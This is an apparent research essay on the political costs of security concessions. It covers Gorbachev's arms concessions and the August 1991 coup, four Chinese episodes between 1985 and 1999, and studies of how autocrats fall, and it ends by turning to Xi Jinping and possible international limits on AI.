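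Marshal Akhromeyev was on holiday in Sochi with his wife and grandchildren when the Emergency Committee took power. He flew to Moscow, offered Yanayev his help and worked through the 20th in the Kremlin and the Defence Ministry. He and Baklanov organised a group to collect information, which produced two reports for the Committee. He also drafted a speech that Yanayev did not like. He was never a member of the Committee. Some writers credit him with the plan to storm the White House, but the deputies of Kryuchkov and Yazov directed that planning, and his part is uncertain.

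On 22 August, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev wrote to Gorbachev. In the published text of the letter, he admitted that nobody had summoned him from Sochi and that he had expected the coup to fail. He had been convinced since 1990 that the country was heading for ruin, and had wanted to say so publicly. He gave the break-up of the state as his reason and did not present the coup as a response to any treaty. He may not have listed every grievance, but having already betrayed Gorbachev, he had nothing left to gain by hiding resentment over the treaties.

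He was found hanged in his Kremlin office on 24 August, aged 68. He left messages for his family and wrote that he could not go on living while the institutions he had served were collapsing. In another note, he wrote that the cord had broken at his first attempt. The official finding was suicide. Varennikov doubted it, and others asked why a marshal had not used his pistol, or guessed that someone had killed him to protect other conspirators. None of them produced evidence of murder. Yazov, who knew him well, thought he had killed himself because he could not accept what had happened to his country.

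### Would the coup have happened without the concessions?

The coup would probably have happened at about the same time without the arms concessions. If Gorbachev had kept the Oka missile and the half-million soldiers and signed no treaty with the Americans, he would still have faced republics that wanted independence, a collapsing economy and ministers who wanted emergency rule. He would still have needed a new Union Treaty, and Kryuchkov would still have heard that he was about to lose his job. Gorbachev would also have had a larger military budget to fund, with no more goods in the shops.

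Yazov's role is the main reason to think the arms concessions may have contributed to the coup. The KGB could isolate Gorbachev at Foros, but the plotters needed the defence minister to send tanks into Moscow. Yazov owed his career to Gorbachev, and by every account he joined reluctantly. A Defence Ministry spokesman said that others had talked him into it, and an aide attributed his conduct to party loyalty. He had spent four years defending concessions to angry officers, which may have made him easier to persuade. If the concessions were decisive, the plot depended on them even though nobody launched it because of them. No testimony from Yazov settles this, and the threat to his own post is at least as good an explanation.

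The withdrawal from Eastern Europe had a more visible effect than the treaties. It worsened the officers' housing shortage and encouraged the Baltic republics, which had watched Poland and Hungary leave the bloc unpunished. Gorbachev could have destroyed the missiles and still tried to hold Eastern Europe by force, so these effects came more from his refusal to use the army there than from his arms agreements.

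The concessions may also have made the army less willing to defend Gorbachev. The officers who balked at carrying out the coup on 20 and 21 August mostly wanted to avoid bloodshed or had sided with Yeltsin, and few acted out of loyalty to Gorbachev. The army had been no more loyal to Khrushchev when he was ousted in 1964.

### What Gorbachev could still offer

The coup failed, but Gorbachev still lost power. Siegelbaum's *The August Coup* compares him with the Provisional Government of 1917, which survived General Kornilov's revolt but saw the Bolsheviks take the credit. *Eltsin Humiliates Gorbachev* (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, 1991) recounts that on 23 August Yeltsin made Gorbachev read incriminating cabinet minutes aloud to the Russian parliament and pressed him to endorse decrees Yeltsin had issued during the crisis. The next day Gorbachev resigned as General Secretary. On 29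 August the Supreme Soviet voted 279 to 37 to revoke his special powers, according to RFE/RL's *Daily Report No. 165* (1991). Several speakers pointed out that he had rarely used these powers, but the majority was more worried that the Committee had used them.

The same weakness gave Washington a reason to hurry. More than 3,000 strategic warheads were stationed outside Russia, in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, and smaller tactical weapons were spread across fourteen of the fifteen republics. At a meeting on 5 September Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, argued that a voluntary break-up of the Soviet Union served American interests, and Baker replied by pointing to the war in Yugoslavia. Bush wanted reductions while Gorbachev could still make them. According to the National Security Archive, Bush dropped long-held American positions, including the navy's insistence on keeping tactical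 nuclear weapons aboard its ships. Gorbachev had proposed removing those weapons at the Malta summit in 1989.

Bush announced his measures on 27 September without waiting for a treaty. Gorbachev replied on 5 October, promising to destroy the army's nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and to take tactical nuclear weapons off ships. He would also reduce strategic warheads to 5,000, a thousand fewer than START allowed, stop nuclear tests for a year and cut the armed forces by another 700,000 men. Officers had fought for months over 239 Oka missiles in 1987, and he was now giving up the nuclear warheads for all the army's short-range missiles. Of the men best placed to resist him, Yazov, Kryuchkov and Baklanov were in prison, Akhromeyev was dead, and Pugo had shot himself dead as police came to his flat.

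He had also lost most of the means to carry out such promises. The Archive judges that the offers came too late for him to implement fully, but that the exchange kept hundreds or even thousands of warheads from remaining in the republics when the Union ended. In late October Yeltsin announced a separate economic programme for Russia that would cut off most of the central government's money and shrink its Foreign Ministry by 90 per cent. More than 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters chose independence on 1 December. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the Soviet Union, and Yeltsin telephoned Bush with the news before anyone told Gorbachev.

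Gorbachev resigned as president on 25 December. Yeltsin renewed the October promises in January, and by May 1992 the army had moved the tactical nuclear weapons from the other republics to Russia.

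## What concessions cost earlier Chinese leaders

Between 1985 and 1999 Chinese leaders also made concessions that some of their own officers or officials resented, though none was as large as Gorbachev's. China's institutions resembled the Soviet ones, but its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answered to the Central Military Commission, a party body whose chairman was not always the party's general secretary. Deng Xiaoping chaired the commission from 1981 to 1989 and was China's real ruler while other men led the party in name.

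The evidence on Chinese leaders is weaker than the evidence on Soviet ones. The Chinese Communist Party keeps its Politburo records closed, so historians depend on memoirs, official chronologies, foreign transcripts, Hong Kong newspapers and anonymous interviews.

### Deng's cut of one million troops, 1985

According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985), the general secretary, Hu Yaobang, told reporters in Wellington, New Zealand, on 19 April 1985 that China would cut its forces by one million men, and a London institute put their strength at 4 million. The cut was therefore about a quarter, compared with a tenth for Gorbachev's in 1988 and a third for Khrushchev's plan of 1960. Deng asked no other country for anything in return. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Troop Cut to Save Money, Deng Says*, he told a Burmese visitor that he wanted to save money, though some diplomats thought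 he was signalling to Vietnam and Moscow that China wanted less tension.

On 4 June, Deng (1985) explained the decision to senior officers in *Speech At An Enlarged Meeting of the Military Commission*. He began with the army's own interest, saying it had too many men to disperse or command properly in a war. He then argued that war was no longer imminent, because only the two superpowers could start a world war and each could destroy the other. Finally, he asked the officers to "wait patiently for a few years" for modern equipment. By the end of the century, he said, the economy would have more than quadrupled and the country could afford it.

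Deng also said he thought nobody at the meeting disagreed. This is weak evidence of consent, since Hu had announced the cut to the world six weeks earlier and an officer who objected would have been contradicting the country's ruler to his face. Deng did admit that finding new jobs for several hundred thousand officers would be difficult, a problem his old comrade Yang Shangkun had pointed out.

The government tried to provide jobs and housing. In June the civil affairs minister said it would spend $350 million on resettlement, or about $350 for each man. The civil service would take 100,000 officers and 400,000 enlisted men, and local labour departments would find work for the other half million. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985) reported that the state had already built 30,000 flats for retired officers and was preparing to build 47,000 more. These plans were still promises, and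 some soldiers discharged since the late 1970s reportedly had trouble adjusting to civilian life. But Deng planned for the displaced officers from the start. Three years later Chernyaev urged Gorbachev to do the same, without much success.

Deng also removed men who might have led an opposition. The army had resisted some of his earlier reforms. According to ChinaFile's *The End of the Long March*, he dismissed several conservative regional commanders that summer, including Li Desheng, a Politburo member. He reduced the number of military regions from eleven to seven. A declassified CIA assessment reports that by September he and his allies had retired nine Politburo members with military ties and replaced all but one of the deputy chiefs in the PLA's three main departments. The army's share of the Central Committee fell to 16 per cent, the lowest ever.

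The purge alone does not explain why Deng faced no comparable revolt, since Gorbachev dismissed generals too. Deng had been the political commissar of a major army in the civil war and had later run the general staff, and old comrades served with him on the Commission, so few officers could accuse him of not understanding war. They also had less to complain about than Soviet officers did. Deng gave up no modern missiles or allied territory, he let in no foreign inspectors, and he could say that a smaller army would fight better. Chinese officers also had no elected parliament or freer press in which to attack him.

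In June 1989 Deng ordered troops to clear protesters from Tiananmen Square. At least one senior commander refused, but enough of the army obeyed to carry out the order, and troops killed large numbers of civilians. Deng had kept the army's obedience through the largest troop cut of his rule. Gorbachev could not have counted on such obedience in 1991. The cut does not show whether Deng could also have persuaded the officers to accept an unequal treaty with a rival.

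### Hu Yaobang and Japan

Hu Yaobang lost his post as general secretary in January 1987, and one of the complaints against him was that he was too friendly to Japan. This was a serious charge against a Chinese leader because Japan had invaded and occupied much of China in the 1930s and 1940s. In November 1983 he told the Japanese prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, that he would not oppose an "appropriate enhancement" of Japan's defences, according to records described by The Japan Times (2017). That was the nearest he came to a security concession, but the remark stayed in Japanese files for more than thirty years, and no account of his fall mentions it.

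Hu's critics later blamed him alone for two friendly gestures toward Japan. In 1984 he gave Nakasone dinner at his home, and that autumn China hosted 3,000 young Japanese. The Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Hu Yaobang's Fall and Japan-China Relations in the 1980s*, a commentary based on Chinese memoirs and Japanese transcripts, also gives Hu's side. By this account, the party secretariat had ruled that he could return Nakasone's hospitality. Hu maintained that the Foreign Ministry had proposed inviting 10,000 young people, and that he reduced the number after the Politburo Standing Committee had approved the plan. These details come from his daughter and a sympathetic colleague. If they are right, other leaders shared in the decisions.

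Relations worsened in August 1985, when Nakasone visited the Yasukuni Shrine. The shrine honours Japan's war dead, including convicted war criminals. Chinese students demonstrated, and Hu said people were criticising him as pro-Japanese. Zhao Ziyang, then premier, recalled that Deng complained about the dinner, saying China "should not engage in personal diplomacy". The Japanese ambassador heard rumours that Hu was in danger but had no hard evidence. Nakasone stayed away from the shrine in 1986 and later said he had done so to protect Hu.

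Officially, Hu fell because of how he handled student demonstrations in December 1986. According to the 8964 Museum, he wanted to talk to the students, and on 30 December Deng Xiaoping blamed him for failing to resist "bourgeois liberalisation", the party's term for Western political ideas. Zhao later named this as the main cause of Hu's fall, and so did Deng Liqun, one of Hu's fiercest critics, who disagreed with Zhao about liberal reform.

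The dates suggest that the protests mostly affected the timing of Hu's fall. The three most powerful elders, including Deng, met in late October to discuss retirement. The CIA's *Key Questions in the Fall of China's Hu Yaobang* (1987) cites two accounts in which Deng had decided by November, before the December demonstrations, to replace Hu at the party congress the following October. The agency called many of its answers speculative, but it thought Hu's most important mistake had been to press Deng, who was 82, to retire.

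Later work supports this view. In the Japanese transcripts of November 1986, Hu promises Nakasone a large and early change of leadership, while Deng says that such a change will take about fifteen years. Robert Suettinger's 2024 biography of Hu, which draws on a wide range of Chinese material, also treats the retirement of elders as the real cause of Hu's fall, according to The Strategist's *Bookshelf* (2025). Suettinger was one of the CIA's leading China analysts (Shambaugh 2025, *What If Hu Yaobang Had Lived?*), so his judgment may not be fully independent of the agency's. Matson (2025), reviewing the biography in *The Conscience of the Party*, was surprised to find so little in it about Japan.

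Hu's dealings with Japan may have hurt him most because he was indiscreet with its leaders. At a dinner, he told Nakasone that he wanted to promote two younger men, Hu Qili and Wang Zhaoguo, and an official there asked the Japanese to keep it quiet. After Hu's fall, a party document for regional military commanders reportedly accused him of presenting Hu Qili to foreign visitors as his heir. The British Embassy in Beijing knew of the document from a Reuters story. If the report is accurate, the complaint was about the succession, not about Japan. Hu had angered colleagues in a similar way in November 1983, when he publicly warned that China might cancel Zhao's visit to Washington over a Senate resolution on Taiwan. Zhao and Chen Yun, one of the most powerful elders, criticised him for acting without authorisation. Since he had been harsh to a foreign country that time, they seem to have minded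 his habit of acting alone more than any softness towards foreigners.

Hu had no support in the army. Deng repeatedly tried to give him a military role and failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Talkative Hu Yaobang May at Last Have Tripped Over His Tongue*, and Deng's old comrades refused to have Hu as the next chairman of the Central Military Commission. From 10 January senior officials spent six days criticising him. Matson, following Suettinger, writes that only Xi Zhongxun, the father of China's present leader, defended him. An enlarged meeting of the Politburo then accepted Hu's resignation, and he lost his influence, though he kept his Politburo seat. The American embassy heard that Deng had called the enlarged meeting because he could not get a decisive vote from the regular members, but this is hearsay.

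### The nuclear test ban, 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. China took part in the talks from their start in January 1994 and signed the treaty when it opened for signature on 24 September 1996. Jiang Zemin, then general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission, had never served in the army. Arnett, writing for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, called China's acceptance a watershed in its arms control policy.

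A ban suited the countries that had already tested most. The United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, and China would finish with 45. Chinese weapons designers therefore had good reason to want more tests first, and they got some of them. China exploded six devices during the talks, the last on 29 July 1996. The negotiations ended on 22 August, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

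Chinese negotiators also objected to the rules for inspecting suspected tests, according to the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), an Indian research institute. They did not want a country to be able to request an inspection based on its own satellites and other intelligence, because the United States and Russia had far more of both. They also wanted each inspection to require approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member executive council, or 34 members. The final text requires only 30.

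It is uncertain how far the officers were behind these objections. The Carnegie Endowment's *Chinese Reactions to the Tests* credits the PLA with substantial influence over the Foreign Ministry, because the PLA had both an interest in arms control and professional knowledge of it. The study finds signs of that influence in both China's resistance to international security agreements and its support for them. The PLA was thus in a similar position to the Soviet General Staff, whose experts both drafted and opposed arms proposals. Outsiders' guesses about China's motives add little. A 1999 commentary in The Japan Times reported speculation about foreign pressure and Japanese aid, and offered its own assumption that China had expected a technical breakthrough that would make tests unnecessary.

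Jiang suffered none of the five costs in any visible form. The last six tests may have been advance compensation, though no known document records such a bargain. He also gave up less than the signature implied. NTI's *Nuclear Testing* explains that the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and that China is one of several that have signed but not ratified. The United States is another, and its Senate's rejection of the treaty in October 1999 gave Chinese leaders a simple reason not to ratify, which explains the delay since then without a military veto. China has instead observed a testing moratorium since 1996, which a later leader could end more easily than he could withdraw from a treaty in force.

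### Zhu Rongji's offer to join the WTO, 1999

China applied in 1986 to join the predecessor of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the body through which governments agree trade rules. By 1999 it needed American agreement to join the WTO. Zhu Rongji, premier since 1998, arrived in the United States on 6 April with a far better offer than Washington had expected. China would cut tariffs, admit more American wheat, beef and citrus fruit, and open telecommunications, banking and insurance to foreign companies.

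In *China and the WTO*, Fewsmith (1999) reconstructed the politics from interviews with unnamed Chinese observers that summer and autumn. He concluded that an enlarged Politburo meeting had probably approved broad concessions in late February, with Jiang clearly in favour. President Bill Clinton's foreign policy advisers wanted to accept the Chinese offer, but his domestic advisers warned that Congress would reject it without more protection for American industries. Clinton sided with his domestic advisers, and Zhu went home with little more than an agreement on agriculture.

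The American trade office then posted a 17-page list of the Chinese concessions on its website. Fewsmith thinks it wanted to win over American business and to stop China from withdrawing the offer. But Zhu's opponents also learned from the list exactly what he had been willing to give, when he had gained nothing in return. Zhu had foreseen this danger, saying in an interview published by the USC US-China Institute that he was very worried the Chinese people might accuse him of "trading in principles".

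Student demonstrators and people writing online called Zhu Rongji a traitor. Others called the concessions the "new 21 demands", after the demands with which Japan had tried to dominate China in 1915. Wu Jichuan, the minister responsible for telecommunications, reportedly offered to resign. *Behind China's World Trade Organization agreement with the USA* (Lai, 2001) lists six ministries and a state bureau that asked who had decided on the concessions and why nobody had consulted them.

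Fewsmith heard the same complaint in June, but the people he interviewed in October denied that Zhu had excluded any ministry. Both versions may be partly true. If ministries sent representatives to the February meeting, the representatives knew that Jiang wanted a deal and had little reason to speak against it.

On 8 May American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia. Washington called it a mistake, but many Chinese officials did not believe this. Nationalist officers now said that the real traitor was Jiang, who had sought closer relations with the United States. At a Politburo meeting soon after, Li Peng, the former premier who now headed the legislature, reportedly declared his full support for Jiang and attacked Zhu instead. He complained that Zhu ran the economy without reporting to his colleagues, had put responsibility for the American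 trip on Jiang, and was pushing through too many reforms at once, but none of these complaints was an argument against joining the WTO.

Fewsmith writes that Jiang agreed with Li, while Lai writes that Jiang told the Politburo that Zhu had stayed within its instructions and that all its members were responsible. The two accounts may describe different meetings, but both depend on leaks from people who had reason to take sides.

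Jiang protected himself through public criticism of the United States and new military appointments. In June the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, compared the United States at length to Nazi Germany, apparently with his approval. In September the party added two generals and Hu Jintao, then vice-president, to the Central Military Commission, and Fewsmith believes Jiang did this to tighten his control over the army. Zhu stayed in office but by June had lost responsibility for reforming state enterprises, and he reportedly offered to resign several times. Zweig, in *China's Stalled "Fifth Wave"*, found that much of Zhu's reform programme had stalled by late 2000, though the WTO dispute was only one of several likely reasons.

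Clinton soon regretted his refusal. He telephoned Jiang twice that autumn, and the two governments signed an agreement in Beijing on 15 November, after Zhu had met the American negotiators himself. Lai reports that they settled on foreign ownership of 49 to 50 per cent in telecommunications, where the Americans had claimed 51 in their list. Fewsmith judged the agreement roughly as strong as the April offer and Jiang its main winner. Almost the same concession had weakened Zhu in the spring. The embassy bombing made his position worse, but the attacks on him had begun before it, when his concessions were public and China had nothing in return.

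### Who paid

| | Authority over the army | Consultation of the losers | Compensation | Rival's response | Cost to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng, 1985 | Very strong | Officers met after the announcement | Jobs, flats and a promise of later equipment | He asked for none | None visible |
| Hu, 1987 | None | Colleagues reportedly approved the youth visits | None known | Nakasone avoided the shrine in 1986 | Removal, mainly for other reasons |
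| Jiang, 1996 | Held the chair, had no military career | PLA experts took part | Perhaps the last six tests | Washington signed but did not ratify | None visible |
| Zhu, 1999 | None | Disputed | None known for the ministries | Refusal and publication, then agreement | Lost powers and allies, kept his post |

Deng and Jiang, who chaired the Central Military Commission, kept their power through these episodes, while Hu and Zhu, who had no authority over the army, suffered politically. The chairmanship let Deng and Jiang promote and dismiss officers, and it made other leaders reluctant to attack them directly. Li Peng could weaken the policy toward the United States by criticising Zhu, without challenging Jiang. Gorbachev had less of this protection. He announced his largest concessions himself, and after Shevardnadze resigned in December 1990 he had no prominent colleague left to take the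 blame for them.

Gorbachev wanted the Politburo to share responsibility for not using force in Eastern Europe, but approval by colleagues protected Hu and Zhu less than they might have hoped. Hu's colleagues reportedly approved the Japanese youth visits, and Zhu's probably approved the trade offer, yet both men became open to attack once they had lost the ruler's full support. Compensating the people harmed may have protected leaders better, but Deng's case is the only one in which the state clearly paid them, and he would have been hard to challenge anyway.

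Nakasone was a friendly rival, but his restraint could not save a Chinese leader who was losing a struggle over something else. Clinton's refusal hurt Zhu much more than Nakasone's restraint had helped that leader, because it gave Zhu's opponents proof that he had offered too much.

Leaders also choose which concessions to make, so the four episodes may make concessions look safer than they are. If Jiang had expected the army to rebel over the test ban, he could have refused to sign, and there would be no case to study. None of the four episodes required China to destroy modern weapons under foreign inspection, as Gorbachev did with the Oka missile.

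## Studies of autocrats who back down

The Soviet and Chinese episodes are too few to show how often concessions lead to a leader's removal. Political scientists have tried to get round this by comparing hundreds of leaders and disputes, or by running experiments on the public. Most study wars, coups and military threats, which are easier to date and count than treaty concessions, so their results apply only indirectly to Gorbachev.

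### Who removes dictators

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik listed the 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by unconstitutional means. He left out natural deaths, elections, hereditary successions and regular votes by a ruling body. He could establish how 303 of the leaders fell.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share of the 303 |
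|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls any forced removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. He includes Khrushchev's fall in 1964, although the Central Committee approved it. Insiders remain the most common threat even if leaders who lasted less than a year are excluded.

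Svolik's 68 per cent is a share of the leaders who fell, so it does not measure the risk of ruling or of making a concession. Suppose 100 dictators signed unpopular treaties and three later lost power, two of them to insiders. Insiders would account for two-thirds of the removals, but 97 leaders would have stayed in power. Svolik's count also does not record why the insiders acted.

His distinction between two kinds of autocrat is more useful here. The allies of a "contested" autocrat can restrain him by threatening to rebel. An "established" autocrat has taken so much power that the threat is no longer credible. He usually takes that power in steps. His allies may let each step pass because they are unsure whether a rebellion would succeed, and after several steps they can no longer stop him. Established autocrats tend to lose power for reasons unrelated to their allies: Stalin died of a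 stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, and an uprising toppled Muammar Gaddafi.

Bodies such as a politburo can slow this process, because regular meetings and fixed rules let a leader's allies see when he is breaking an agreement to share power. Svolik's example of a working arrangement is China from Jiang Zemin onwards, but the book came out in November 2012, the month Xi Jinping became general secretary.

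### When elites can punish a leader

Even allies who could remove a leader need a reason to do so. In *Dictators at War and Peace*, Weeks asks why some autocrats are punished at home for foreign policy failures while others survive almost any failure. Her answer begins with "audience costs", the penalty a leader faces at home for making a public threat and then backing down. Weeks argues that many autocrats can face this penalty because they have to fear their colleagues. Scholars had long assumed that only democracies could impose much of a penalty, since autocrats have no voters to fear.

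Those colleagues have to coordinate, and an official who moves against the leader alone is likely to be ruined. Whether he can safely sound out others depends largely on who controls the secret police. If a plotter must approach 20 people and each approach carries a 2 per cent chance of exposure, the plot stays secret about 67 per cent of the time. If the leader's informers raise the chance of exposure to 20 per cent per approach, that figure falls to about 1 per cent. The men who removed Khrushchev waited until they had the KGB on their side, and he had no police force of his own to warn him.

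The colleagues must also expect to survive the leader's removal. Nearly all of Khrushchev's senior officials kept their posts after he fell, because they did not owe their careers to him personally. A leader who rules alone appoints relatives and dependants who would probably fall with him. Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia, for example, raised obscure men to high office. Such officials may prefer a bad leader to an uncertain future without him.

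The main difference between a party regime and a personalist one is how much power the leader holds personally. In a party regime, the party controls most access to office and has some influence over policy. In a personalist regime, the leader personally controls the security services, and careers depend on his favour. Some countries have both a ruling party and a leader with this kind of personal control, and Weeks classified these hybrids as personalist in her statistical work.

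She tested the argument on 1,582 military disputes that began between 1946 and 1999. She could not directly observe how leaders would have been punished for backing down, since leaders try to avoid situations where that would happen. Instead she recorded whether the threatened or attacked state responded with military action. That state should have been less willing to resist if it thought the challenger's leader would be punished for retreating.

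The estimated chance that the target state would resist, after allowing for military power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute, was about 27 per cent when the challenger was either a democracy or a party regime. It was 37 per cent for military regimes and 48 per cent for personalist ones. For new democracies it was 44 per cent, perhaps because foreigners could not yet tell whether the formal rules for removing a leader would work. The results held with the Soviet Union and China excluded.

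These figures support the idea that foreign governments treat party regimes differently, but they do not show that colleagues punish a leader who backs down. The article *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* also puts more weight on a free press, the rules for appointing and removing the executive, and the history of rivalry between the two countries. Weeks thought a free press unnecessary, because insiders would know about a retreat anyway. The disagreement matters for a concession like the one over the Oka, because Gorbachev kept it from most of the Politburo for twelve weeks, and members who had not heard about it could not punish him for it, even if they had the power to.

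A bigger obstacle to applying the theory to arms control is that its strict form covers only punishment for bluffing. Colleagues punish a leader because his bluff has damaged the country's reputation or shown that he is incompetent, whether or not they disliked the retreat itself. Gorbachev had never threatened anyone over the Oka, and his officers objected mostly because they wanted to keep the missile.

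### What a leader loses when he falls

A leader also has to consider what will happen to him after he loses office. In Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans's model, a leader concedes more readily if the outcome of a dispute has little effect on his hold on power, and if he would suffer little after losing power. Suppose a concession raises his chance of removal by 5 percentage points. If he would retire quietly and values avoiding that at 10 units, the added risk is an expected loss of half a unit. If he would go to prison and values avoiding that at 100, the expected loss is 5 units, and he needs a much better agreement to justify the concession.

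Debs and Goemans found that the outcome of a war affects an autocrat's tenure more than a democrat's, even though the autocrat does not face re-election. Democratic leaders also fare better after leaving office, so an autocrat has more reason to fear a settlement that looks like defeat. But their study was about wars, and a treaty signed in peacetime seldom produces so clear a loser. Its critics may need years to persuade others that the country lost.

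A conciliatory leader can be worse off in a partly free political system than in a democracy or a dictatorship. In one formal model, a leader in a limited democracy risks losing power if hawks turn against him, while their support can keep him in power when more peaceful citizens oppose him, so he has more reason to please hawks than doves. In a full democracy, voters who feel safe would want a dovish leader. A dictator in the model also responds less aggressively to a foreign threat than an elected leader would.

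### Experiments on Chinese opinion

Researchers cannot run experiments on a politburo, so they have run them on Chinese citizens. They give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story and compare the answers. Because the groups are random, a difference between large groups probably comes from the wording. This method can show that a justification changes what people tell a researcher, but not whether it would work on someone with a career or a weapons programme to protect.

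For *Can China Back Down?* (2017), Quek and Johnston presented people in China in 2015 with an imaginary conflict with Japan to learn what a leader could say to make a retreat more acceptable. Four approaches seemed promising: threatening economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country, accepting mediation by the United Nations, and pointing out what a war would cost the economy. American military threats could instead make the public more hostile. Quek and Johnston contrast these results with the common view that nationalism leaves Chinese leaders little room to compromise, and cite evidence that the leaders may prefer more flexibility in a crisis.

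Some of the four justifications would suit a treaty better than others. A leader limiting his own weapons can talk about peace and economic costs, as both Deng and Gorbachev did, but he cannot offer sanctions as a substitute for the weapons he is giving up. The finding about American threats applies to a treaty more easily. A concession would probably be harder to defend if the public thought Washington had forced it on China than if it were presented as China's own idea.

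Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, studied how people react when a government makes threats and then does not act. They ran two experiments about China's territorial and maritime disputes, one with an imaginary scenario and one that selectively reminded people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened to use force, which resembles the audience costs that scholars had found in democracies. But respondents approved of vague threats even when the government did not act on them, so a leader may gain from sounding tough as long as he does not threaten anything specific.

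Weiss and Dafoe also found that approval of restraint rose when the government described it as a step towards future success, or reminded people of past injustice by foreign powers. Deng used the first argument when he promised his officers better equipment later, and it worked partly because the economy was growing. Gorbachev made a similar promise in 1988, but shortages in the shops then got worse.

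Other research suggests that the Chinese government has some control over how much trouble public anger causes it. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that the government sends other governments a signal when it allows or stops anti-foreign protests. Protests are risky to permit and hard to repress, so a leader who permits them makes it harder for himself to back down and makes his tough position more believable. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, extends the argument to anger online. In his account of the 2012 crisis over Scarborough Shoal, a reef that China seized from Philippine control, online nationalism helped deter resistance, while the state's visible management of the anger reassured the other side that the threat was conditional.

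If people tolerate empty bluster from their leaders, foreign negotiators have grounds to doubt a Chinese leader who says that his public will not let him concede. *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* (Tønnesson 2023) reviewed three decades of crises and concluded that Beijing tends to back down when a major conflict looms, while keeping up heavy rhetoric. That pattern fits the finding that people do tolerate such bluster. But the government does not fully control opinion. The dissertation *Harnessing the Masses* finds that popular nationalism reduced imports and direct investment from Japan during the 2012 island dispute. It also concludes that citizens weigh the costs of a conflict for themselves and that their support for a hard line can fade.

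Opinion also changes with events abroad. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* draws on surveys of 4,008 people in June 2022 and another 3,193 in June 2023. The invasion modestly but measurably increased support for using military force, in general and against Taiwan. It also made respondents more inclined to think that peaceful solutions were impossible and that force could be morally acceptable. The answers Quek and Johnston collected in 2015 may therefore be a poor guide to how the public would react to a similar concession now.

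The experiments closest to arms control concern the security dilemma, in which each country arms to defend itself and alarms the other by doing so. Quek has worked on parallel experiments on this subject in China and the United States, according to *Faculty members*, a University of Hong Kong staff page. The experiments showed that encouraging people to see the situation from the rival's side can backfire. Someone who considers how the rival sees things may conclude that the rival is hostile, so understanding the other country's fears may not lead the public to support a treaty.

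All these experiments measure the opinion of ordinary citizens. A general who opposes a missile treaty may know the missile's range, command the unit that would lose it, and have friends whose factories build it. An appeal to China's peaceful identity gives him nothing in return for the missile. He may also be less hostile to a concession than the public is. Soviet officers, for example, accepted most of the INF Treaty because they feared the Pershing II.

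### How well the findings fit Gorbachev

In August 1991 Gorbachev's own ministers tried to overthrow him, the kind of threat from inside the regime that Svolik's count would lead one to expect. But his eventual fall fits the five categories poorly. The coup failed, and he resigned four months later because the leaders of the republics had dissolved the Soviet Union.

Weeks's theory explains the coup better than the years before it. The Soviet Union was a party regime whose leader did not personally control the KGB, which bugged Gorbachev in the summer of 1991. The party elite had the means to dismiss him as General Secretary long before that, but by the spring of 1991 doing so would have left the party with both him and Yeltsin as opponents. Weeks stresses that officials punish a leader only if they expect to survive his fall, and by 1991 many party officials could not expect to survive Gorbachev's.

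An official's dependence on a leader protects the leader only while the official expects to keep his job, which makes Yazov a harder case for the theory. Gorbachev had promoted him over more senior men, much as Haile Selassie promoted his ministers, so he should have been among the last to rebel. Yazov stayed loyal through four years of concessions, but turned against Gorbachev once he was facing dismissal and had less to lose.

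Gorbachev came closest to backing down in the strict sense in February 1987, when he dropped his public demand that a missile treaty include limits on SDI. Audience-cost theory would predict some punishment for this retreat, yet the Politburo approved it without dissent. Giving up the Oka missile did him more political damage, although he had made no threat over it. His officers' anger depended on the military value of what he gave up and on how he had excluded them, and the crisis studies were not designed to measure either.

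Debs and Goemans's model fits Gorbachev's willingness to concede fairly well. Khrushchev had lived out his life on a pension, and after Stalin's death the party had taken away the KGB's power to try and sentence officials, so a Soviet leader could expect to survive his removal. The model of limited democracy fits less well. Under that model, Gorbachev should have become less conciliatory once elections and a freer press gave the hawks a platform in 1989. He did appoint hardliners in the winter of 1990, but between the elections and the coup he accepted a united Germany in NATO and signed the CFE and START treaties.

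## A Chinese leader who accepts limits on AI

By early December 2026 Xi Jinping had agreed to discuss AI risks with the United States and to open a channel for reporting AI accidents, but he had not accepted any limit that a foreign inspector could check. The political risk of a firmer promise would depend on who objected and what they could do about it, and in that respect Xi is better placed than Gorbachev was. But he might have more to lose from restraint, because the Chinese party expects AI to make the country richer and stronger, whereas the weapons Gorbachev gave up were draining the Soviet economy.

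### The chairman and his generals

Xi became general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission on the same day in November 2012. His predecessor, Hu Jintao, had led the party for almost two years before Jiang Zemin gave up the chairmanship. Under the party's "chairman responsibility system", which it wrote into its constitution in 2017, the chairman decides and the other members of the commission advise. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, the only one of Xi's three main posts with a term limit.

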